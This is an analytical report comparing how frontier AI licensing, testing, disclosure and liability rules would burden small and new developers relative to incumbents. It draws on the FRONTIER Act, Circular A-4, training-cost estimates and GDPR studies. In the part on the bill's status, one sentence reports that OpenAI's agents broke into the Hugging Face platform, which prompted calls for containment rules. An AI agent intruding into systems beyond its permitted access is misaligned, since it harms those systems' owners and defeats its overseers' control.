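# How frontier AI rules burden new and small developers compared with large incumbents, and whether that changes which rule is best

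## What choice is being compared, and which rules are on the table?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Laws usually try to identify these models with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A typical threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators worry that frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon, or could carry out cyberattacks without human supervision.

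A government that wants to reduce such risks can require developers to get permission first (licensing), to run tests or submit to audits (a testing mandate), or to publish and report information (a disclosure mandate). It can also make them pay for harm after it happens (liability). Each option has drawbacks, including reduced competition. A rule can create a barrier to entry, which is a cost or delay that newcomers must bear but incumbents have avoided, have already borne or can bear more easily. With fewer newcomers, buyers may face higher prices and a narrower choice of models. A US agency comparing the options would want to know how much each one reduces competition, and whether that is enough to change which option is best.

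### The four options

The clearest difference between the options is timing. Suppose a company starts training a model in January and wants to release it in June.

Under licensing, the company may not train or release the model without prior government permission. If the licence covers training, the company can't start in January until an official approves; if it covers release, the company must hold the finished model until approval comes. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The idea has lost ground since then, and the heaviest state proposals have failed while more modest ones became law, but licensing still comes up at the federal level. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model amid reports that it could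 find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, then spoke of an executive order under which future models would be released only once "proven safe". The order that the White House issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would first set up a federal testing programme, then use its results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the text on congress.wiki.

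A testing mandate requires specified evaluations or outside audits, whether or not the government must then approve release. The company in the example would test in the spring, on a regular cycle after June, or both. It could release the model once it had done the required testing, even if the results were mediocre, unless another rule attached consequences to them. If a developer must *pass* a test before release, and an official decides what counts as passing, the test is effectively a licence. Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory. Legislators in California and New York considered doing so but dropped the idea, according to CSIS.

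A disclosure mandate applies throughout the period. The company might publish a safety framework (a document describing how it assesses and controls severe risks) before June, a report on the model at release, and notices of serious incidents for as long as people use it. Officials and the public learn more, but the mandate gives no one the power to block the model.

Liability is a duty, enforced through the courts, to pay for harm after it occurs. It requires nothing of the company before then. Liability differs from a fine for breaking a disclosure rule. A company that fails to file a required report may owe the government a penalty even if nobody was hurt, whereas liability arises from an injury and compensates whoever suffered it.

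Legislators can combine these options, and most serious proposals do.

### The developers

An incumbent already sells frontier models at scale. A startup is a young company trying to enter the market or grow in it, usually funded more by investors than by sales. An open-weight developer publishes a model's trained parameters, called weights, so others can run and modify the model. An academic lab builds or studies models at a university or similar institution, mainly for research.

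These groups overlap a good deal. Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, published the weights of its Llama models, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published those of its OLMo models. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and is now an incumbent. So a developer can be small, new or open without being the other two, and a rule that spares it for one of these traits can still burden it for another.

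### Circular A-4 and the comparison it requires

Federal agencies have a standard method for comparing rules. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets it out in Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing the benefits and costs of major rules. The circular supports Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which requires agencies to send significant rules to OMB for review before issuing them.

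An agency following the circular starts with a baseline, which is its best estimate of how the world would look without the rule. It then chooses several realistic alternatives, normally including some stricter and some looser than the one it prefers. It estimates the benefits and costs of each against the same baseline, in money where it can and otherwise in words. The agency can then rank the alternatives by net benefit, which is benefits minus costs. Lost competition can change the ranking only if the size of the loss differs between alternatives. If licensing and disclosure would each cost buyers a billion dollars in lost competition, for example, that loss doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher.

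The baseline for judging a federal frontier AI rule includes the state laws that would apply without it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A federal disclosure mandate modelled on California's would add little cost for a developer that already complies with California's law. It might reduce costs if it replaced several state laws with a single national one, which is a large part of the federal government's stated case for a national framework. Nearly all of the cost of a licensing rule would be new, since no state has enacted one for frontier models.

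OMB first issued Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003 and replaced it on 9 November 2023. The 2023 version lowered the standard rate at which agencies discount future benefits and costs, and let them give extra weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14192*, which told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. An agency would therefore now start from the 2003 text, unless OMB has amended it since.

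The same order also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, unless the law prohibits this, and to keep the total added cost of its rules within an allowance that OMB sets. There are exceptions for costs that a statute requires and for rules concerning national security functions, though it is arguable whether a frontier AI rule would qualify for the second exception. Under Circular A-4, an expensive rule can still rank first if its benefits are large enough, but the allowance includes only costs.

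### Federal law as of December 2026

The United States appears to have no general federal rule on frontier AI in force. According to CSIS, the federal government relied on voluntary arrangements as of June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The government issued one binding measure that month, an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but the directive set no standard for developers in general.

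The position does not appear to have changed in the autumn. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. In late November, members of the House were still circulating outlines and summaries of the laws they hoped to pass.

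### The FRONTIER Act

One of those proposals, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is detailed enough to make the comparison concrete. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write and administer the detailed rules.

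Of the four options, the July bill is mostly a disclosure mandate, with outside audits and assessments for larger developers. Two of its provisions resemble licensing but don't quite amount to it. The first would require a large developer to file an annual statement about its ownership and contacts, and pay a fee, before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The bill gives the Under Secretary no stated ground for refusing a proper filing, so this is closer to registration than to licensing. The second would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the models themselves.

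The Secretary of Commerce would also have an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Unlike a licence, this power would not make developers wait for approval. They could proceed unless the Secretary issued an order, which the Secretary would have to justify if the developer asked for a hearing.

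The bill largely leaves out liability. It provides for civil penalties for breaches of its own duties, in most cases up to $1 million per violation per day, but the summary includes no new right for victims to claim compensation.

The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending, but any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin described the bill as covering a handful of companies and leaving startups alone. That is mostly right about the heavier duties but too strong as a description of the whole bill.

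State law is the most contested part. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted (displaced) state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States would keep their generally applicable laws, which presumably include ordinary negligence law, so liability would stay roughly unchanged. ARI welcomed the revision in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* but still objected to the loss of state safeguards.

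For anyone interested in small developers, the bill's most useful clause may be Section 3(a), which requires the Under Secretary to make every regulation under 5 U.S.C. 553, the federal law on notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. That procedure triggers the Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA), the 1980 law requiring agencies to consider how their rules affect small entities. Circular A-4 would also apply if the rule's economic effects were large enough.

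The timetable could weaken both. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations: the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and the criteria for deciding when a changed model or framework needs new disclosure. Six months is very little time to draft a rule, estimate its costs, take comments and answer them, particularly for an office that doesn't exist yet. Section 553 also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause". Courts tend to read that exception narrowly, but a rule that qualified for it would also be exempt from the RFA's analysis.

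### Status, revisions and the SAFE AI Act

The FRONTIER Act is some way from becoming law. On 23 July the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and in September the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce (*US HB9925*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

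On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to her press release as carried by Targeted News Service. Any provision of the July text may therefore change. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not become law by then, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

On the same day as Trahan's update, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced a competing plan, an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, is sponsoring it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They propose mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties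 and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. They had not yet published a bill and were still asking experts for comments.

"Rivals" is a slightly too strong word for the two plans. In September, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced a joint appeal by Trahan and Beyer for quick action on AI in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The plans differ most plainly on state law. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stricter rules, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would stop them from doing so in the areas it covers. A developer working under the SAFE AI Act could therefore face a federal rule and several state rules at once, which would probably burden a small legal team more than a large one.

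### Who actually makes the choice

Both House plans combine disclosure with outside checking, and neither sponsor group has proposed pre-release licensing or a new liability regime. If Congress passes something like either plan, it will have settled most of the choice among the four options before any agency analyses them. Congress need not follow Circular A-4 or the RFA when it legislates, and an agency can issue only the rules that a statute authorises. Under the July bill, an Under Secretary could not adopt licensing, or liability alone, even if their analysis showed that it would do more good at less cost.

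The analysis would still have some use. Under the 2003 circular, an agency whose statute rules out the best option should identify that constraint and estimate its cost, partly so that Congress can see the figure. The bill would also leave the Under Secretary to decide how demanding a safety framework must be, who may act as an assessor, and which changes to a model require a new report. A strict decision on any of these could make a disclosure rule expensive for a developer with few staff.

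The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers are covered. That decision would depend mainly on which developers' activities present catastrophic risk, though the Under Secretary would also consider the expected effect on regulated developers, among other factors. An Under Secretary who found the rules too hard on smaller developers could therefore release some of them from coverage, but only after also concluding that they posed no catastrophic risk.

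## How hard is it to enter frontier AI before any rule applies?

A rule's effect on entry is the difference between how many new developers would enter without it and how many enter with it. If almost no one could afford to enter even without the rule, a harsh rule can keep out only a few.

Entering frontier AI can mean matching the best models on sale today, which costs a great deal and more every year, or matching what the best models could do a year or so ago, which is much cheaper. People who worry that frontier rules will crush startups and people who reply that such rules affect only giants are probably often thinking of different companies.

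### The cost of training a frontier model

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $25 million to train, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This fits fairly well with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost, "a few $10M's to train".

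The largest models cost more. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that Anthropic's next big training run, which he expects in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That would cost roughly $1 billion at mid-2024 prices. Better chips may have lowered the price since 2024, but the figure gives an idea of the scale.

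These figures leave out failed runs, smaller experiments and researchers' pay. They also apply only if a developer can rent enough chips instead of buying them. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest clusters under construction in May 2025 cost on the order of $10 billion, and hardware investment in the largest training run had been roughly tripling each year.

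The figures in company accounts are much larger. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's 2026 figure is more than $100 million a day, so at Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than one day of that spending.

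Anthropic's total probably overstates the cost of entry, because it presumably includes the cost of serving customers, which a newcomer doesn't have yet. The $70 million pays for only one successful run by a team that already knows what it is doing. For a serious attempt at the frontier, $1 billion seems a reasonable round estimate, though it may be low.

### How many developers have managed it

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They come from 12 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models took that many. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number of developers is almost certainly higher now.

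Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a conservative estimate of 10 and an aggressive estimate of 80. One company can easily account for several of those models, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of developers above 10^26 at the end of 2026.

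Training one frontier model doesn't guarantee a developer a place in the market. Inflection trained a model with 10^25 operations in 2023, and a few months later Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff.

Sales are also concentrated, though few public figures exist. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. The total for these three firms alone is about 2,770, and the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 federal merger guidelines was 1,800. Because the estimate is a year old and comes from an investor in one of the firms, their ranking is less reliable than their combined share.

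The same investor put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023. So the leader can lose its position quickly, but OpenAI lost it to Anthropic and Google, which had billions of dollars behind them.

### Why size helps

A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on equally good models. The one with 100 million paying users needs $10 from each user to recover the money, and the one with 1 million needs $1,000. The average cost falls as sales grow, which economists call an economy of scale.

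Large companies can also get computing power more easily. Suppliers give priority to customers who can commit to years of purchases, and investors lend more readily to companies that already have revenue. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. But even very large companies can fall well short. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

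Data is only partly a barrier to newcomers. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but only a company with customers can see which answers those customers reject and which tasks its model fails. A newcomer without users can narrow this gap by training on the outputs of a stronger model, known as distillation, although the leading companies' terms of service restrict this.

Skilled staff are scarce for everybody. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, though the country still has more of them than any other. But a startup has to hire from the same pool as companies that can offer very high pay and far more computing power, and the computing power may matter to a researcher as much as the pay.

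New developers also have a harder time reaching customers. Google can put a new model into its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft can put one into Office. A startup has to persuade each customer to try something unfamiliar. It also often rents its computers from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which all sell their own models.

### Entering behind the frontier

While spending at the frontier rises, the cost of any particular level of performance falls fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna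 did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The rate varies with the task and with the age of the capability. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They fell about 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, and less than fivefold a year two years later. Other researchers' estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Thirteen-fold is a sensible central figure, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

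It also measures the cost of *using* a model, not of training one. A startup that builds a product on somebody else's model gets the full benefit of falling prices, but one that trains its own is both helped and hurt, because the price it can charge is falling too. If it spends a year catching up with today's best model, the price of what it sells will have dropped by a factor of 13, perhaps much more, since new capabilities get cheaper fastest. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that some of the fall reflects investors covering AI companies' losses. If so, a newcomer with less patient investors would find the low prices especially hard to match.

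Still, plenty of developers do catch up. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), thinks open models threaten the leaders less than that finding suggests, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Both could be right, since followers can enter the market without much trouble but may not make much money there.

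A rule could therefore harm competition either at the frontier or behind it. The frontier has few potential entrants, so losing one would matter a lot. There are many behind it, each with thin margins, so a modest cost could drive out several, although buyers would have more substitutes left than at the frontier.

### Anthropic's training figures, and who a threshold would cover

A model can advance the frontier while staying below a compute threshold of 10^26. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", a phrase backslashN quotes from the article. According to backslashN, a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement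 learning, which follows the initial training on text.

This makes Epoch AI's central projection of 30 models above 10^26 look too high, because it assumed compute for the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It also casts some doubt on the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4.

A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would probably still apply to Anthropic. Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. A single model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the July FRONTIER Act's basic duties. A newcomer with one efficient model might not have those duties, even if its model was as capable as many of Anthropic's.

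This is partly good news for newcomers, but Anthropic's efficiency comes from its own research, and a company without those methods may need more computing power to get the same result. It could then cross 10^26 with a weaker model than one Anthropic trained below that threshold. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three, so this could easily happen to a developer using last year's techniques.

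The other difficulty is political pressure to change the threshold. If capable models keep appearing below it, legislators will want to lower it or replace it with a test of what a model can do. The July bill would not let the Under Secretary lower it, so Congress would have to act. A threshold of 10^25 would cover all 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, and presumably many more by now.

### Who publishes open-weight models

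Some of the most important open-weight developers are very large companies, though policy debates often group them with startups and universities as if they were similar in size. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Meta and NVIDIA have published weights for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

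The Chinese developers are also large or well funded. Alibaba is one of the country's largest technology companies, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are younger firms with substantial backing. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Mistral, in Paris, is small beside Amazon but is not a tiny startup. Its latest release, reported in October, has 1 trillion parameters (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

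Large companies can have commercial reasons to give a model away. Amazon rents out the computers customers use to run models, and NVIDIA sells the chips. They can treat compliance as a cost of selling computing or chips. A nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI has no such business to cover that cost.

Many small open-weight developers never train a large model from scratch. They take published weights, adapt them to a language or a profession, and publish the result. This can cost thousands of dollars instead of millions. Whether a rule applies to them depends on whether it treats an adapted model as a new one and counts the original developer's computing towards the new model's total.

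### Academic labs

Universities are far below all of these thresholds. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) studied what researchers could train with academic resources. It found that a lab could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on four chips in 18 days. The original developers used 64 chips for three days. Four NVIDIA A100 chips, a common type in university clusters, would need about 2,500 years at their full rated speed to perform 10^26 operations.

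Some labs have access to much more computing power, through national supercomputers or partnerships with companies. But a typical academic group studies large models that somebody else has trained, and for many purposes it needs the weights. A researcher who wants to trace how a model represents a fact, or test whether further training removes its safeguards, needs to look inside the model or change it, which they can't do by paying to send questions to a company's server.

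A frontier rule can therefore hurt academic labs without applying to them. If it led Meta or Amazon to stop publishing weights, researchers would lose models they could not replace on their own, and estimates of the rule's compliance costs would not include that loss. Researchers could switch to Chinese models if those remained available and universities were willing to use them.

### A $5 million bill at different scales

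Suppose a new developer must spend $5 million complying with a rule before it can sell anything. That adds 0.5% to the cost of entry for a company spending $1 billion to reach the frontier, which probably wouldn't deter investors. But if a company is spending $10 million to enter behind the frontier, the same expense adds 50% and could well end the project.

Which of these companies has to pay depends on the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, $10 million buys at most about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the entrant that spends that much would fall well below a threshold of 10^26 but could land just above one of 10^25. The smallest developer likely to cross 10^26 would spend about $70 million on its training run, and the same bill would add about 7% to that cost.

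## Why do rules often cost small firms more, and how large has the effect been?

Some of the work of obeying a rule is the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The developer has to read the rule, hire someone who understands it, write the required documents and set up a way to report incidents. These fixed compliance costs don't grow with sales, so they take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue.

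### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Call the fixed cost F, the company's yearly revenue R, and the compliance cost that comes with each dollar of sales v. The company pays F + vR in total. Dividing by R gives the burden as a share of revenue:

burden = F/R + v

If v is the same for every company, only F/R differs between them. With F at $5 million, F/R is 10% for a company earning $50 million a year and 0.025% for one earning $20 billion, a 400-fold gap. If v is 1%, the total burdens are 11% and 1.025%, and the gap shrinks to about elevenfold. Two rules that cost an industry the same amount can therefore affect competition very differently, depending on how much of the cost is fixed.

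In practice, F is rarely the same for everyone, because large companies have more products and staff to bring into compliance. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys on the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They put it at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. For the two companies above, that would be 3.4% and 0.35% of revenue. The smaller company still has the heavier burden, but the gap narrows to about tenfold.

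The formula also leaves out time. A company waiting for permission earns nothing from its product in the meantime, which is why approval delays matter so much to makers of medical devices. The formula also doesn't work for a startup with no sales, because R is zero. The startup pays F out of its investors' money, so it is more useful to compare F with the total cost of getting to market.

### Firms that never start

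A rule can burden existing small firms and also stop new ones from starting. The second effect is harder to see and may be more important.

Suppose a startup needs $8 million to build a product that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 million and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected value is $10 million, so investors expect to gain $2 million. If a rule adds $5 million to the cost of launching, they expect to lose $3 million and don't invest. A company that already has a product worth $100 million can pay the $5 million and stay in business. A later survey of the industry would pick up that company's cost, 5% of its product's value, but miss the startup that was never funded.

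The timing of the cost matters a lot. If the startup owed the $5 million only after succeeding, the expected cost would be $500,000 and the investors would go ahead. Duties that begin at a certain size therefore deter fewer new firms than duties that begin at launch, though some firms may then stay small on purpose, as French companies have done by staying just below 50 employees.

How much buyers lose when a rule deters newcomers depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which ones will succeed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) describes the two extremes. If developers can predict success perfectly, a higher cost removes only products that few people would have used. If they can't predict it at all, a rule that deters a third of newcomers also removes a third of the eventual hits. Frontier AI is probably in between. Investors can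 recognise an experienced team, but even a well-funded developer can fade quickly, as Inflection did.

### When a rule helps incumbents

An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It fits with an older theory from George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, in which organised interests support politicians or regulators and get rules that benefit them, while the costs are spread thinly over everybody else (summarised in *The Interdependence of Hierarchical Institutions*, 2019).

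A fixed cost helps an incumbent only indirectly, if it causes a rival to close, shrink or never enter. By itself, it gives companies no reason to raise prices, because it doesn't make serving another customer more expensive. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue pays $5 million to comply, and the rule drives the $50 million company out of business. If the incumbent picks up a fifth of the lost sales and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $5 million a year and breaks even. If weaker competition also lets it raise prices, a 0.025% increase would bring in another $5 million, as long as customers stayed.

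If no rival leaves, the incumbent loses $5 million. It also loses if the rule applies only to large companies, as the heavier duties in the July FRONTIER Act would, because its smaller rivals then escape the cost. It can't raise prices much if customers can switch to a model the rule doesn't cover, such as a Chinese open-weight model or one trained below the compute threshold. Some incumbents also sell to their rivals, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon may each lose a cloud customer when an AI startup closes.

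The theory is a good reason to be suspicious when an incumbent asks for regulation, as OpenAI did when it argued for licensing in 2023. But the regulation may still be good, since a rule can protect both the public and an incumbent. An incumbent can also benefit from a rule it didn't lobby for. *Who Pays When Shared Infrastructure Fails?* (2026) examines Indian textile and tannery clusters where officials began enforcing pollution rules more strictly. The factories that kept operating were generally larger exporters with their own treatment plants. Political connections may have helped some of them, but the more likely explanation, according to the study, is that they were better able to absorb the shock.

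### Compliance work in American firms

The broadest American evidence doesn't fit the simple formula. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of their wage bills that employers spend on complying with regulation. It scores 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applies the scores to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey covering about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined.

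The share of wages spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Mid-sized firms' share was about 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. These figures imply that the largest firms' share was about 25% higher than the smallest firms', the opposite of what F/R would predict.

The likely explanation is that many American regulations exempt small firms or add duties as firms grow, so the fixed cost F is close to zero for a very small business and then rises. Above 500 employees, the savings from spreading fixed costs over a larger business outweigh the added duties. Large firms also hire compliance specialists, who can do the work for the whole company more cheaply. Trebbi and his coauthors tested whether agencies enforce rules differently by firm size, and found no evidence that this explains the pattern. In 14 million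 job advertisements, mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did, even for the same occupation.

So the developer most at risk from a frontier rule may be a mid-sized company that has just outgrown the exemptions but doesn't yet have the revenue to absorb the cost.

The study understates the burden on newcomers in three ways. It covers only existing firms, so it can't measure how many never started. It doesn't separately count the one-off cost of learning the rules and building systems to follow them, which Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge may be a substantial barrier. It also leaves out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants. That cost is only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys, but a startup without its own lawyers probably relies on outside help much more.

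A company's shortage of cash may matter as well as its size. Kalmenovitz and Koijen (2023), in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, measured companies' exposure to the cost of federal paperwork. Heavier exposure led companies to invest less, hire fewer people and lobby more, and the effects were particularly strong among companies short of finance. An AI startup that depends on investors' money could be short of finance even while spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

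### Phone apps after GDPR

GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to secure the data, keep records and answer people's requests to see or delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is larger. Because the law imposed broadly similar duties on a wide range of companies on the same day, economists have used it to look for effects on the entry of new firms.

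Janßen and her coauthors tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that eventually reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the missing apps included many that people would have wanted. They estimated that slower entry would cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run.

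Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the finding that GDPR drove apps out of Google's Play Store. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and the store lost 116,654 apps in one day more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable fall. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it is hard to see why a European law would remove a third of the apps.

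This criticism is persuasive about the apps that left but weaker on entry, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps on Apple's store had also fallen by about half by late 2018. Google's clean-up can't explain that fall, though a maturing app market might. GDPR applied to any developer with European users, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with. The 32% estimate depends on the entry figure, since the apps that left mostly had few users.

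Developers' own accounts suggest that GDPR caused at least some of the change. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares are much lower than one third and one half, but they count developers instead of apps and leave out anyone who had quit the business.

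### Google, Facebook and their smaller competitors

Websites use outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, scanning the sites 14 times between May and December 2018 with a browser that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 vendors before GDPR took effect and 12.4 one week after, a fall of about 15%.

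The sites mostly kept the big vendors. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, rose 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since concentration among the remaining vendors fell.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had both returned to roughly where they started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The short-run result is more reliable because vendor use had been growing before GDPR, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and websites may have become less cautious once they noticed.

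Google gained a larger share of a smaller number of contracts, and the study had no data on prices, so it doesn't show that Google earned more. But it suggests that a rule can also favour incumbents in a way unrelated to F/R, because customers worried about their own legal risk may choose the supplier they think is most likely to comply. The dominant vendors may also have had better products, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

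### Costs and innovation in the wider economy

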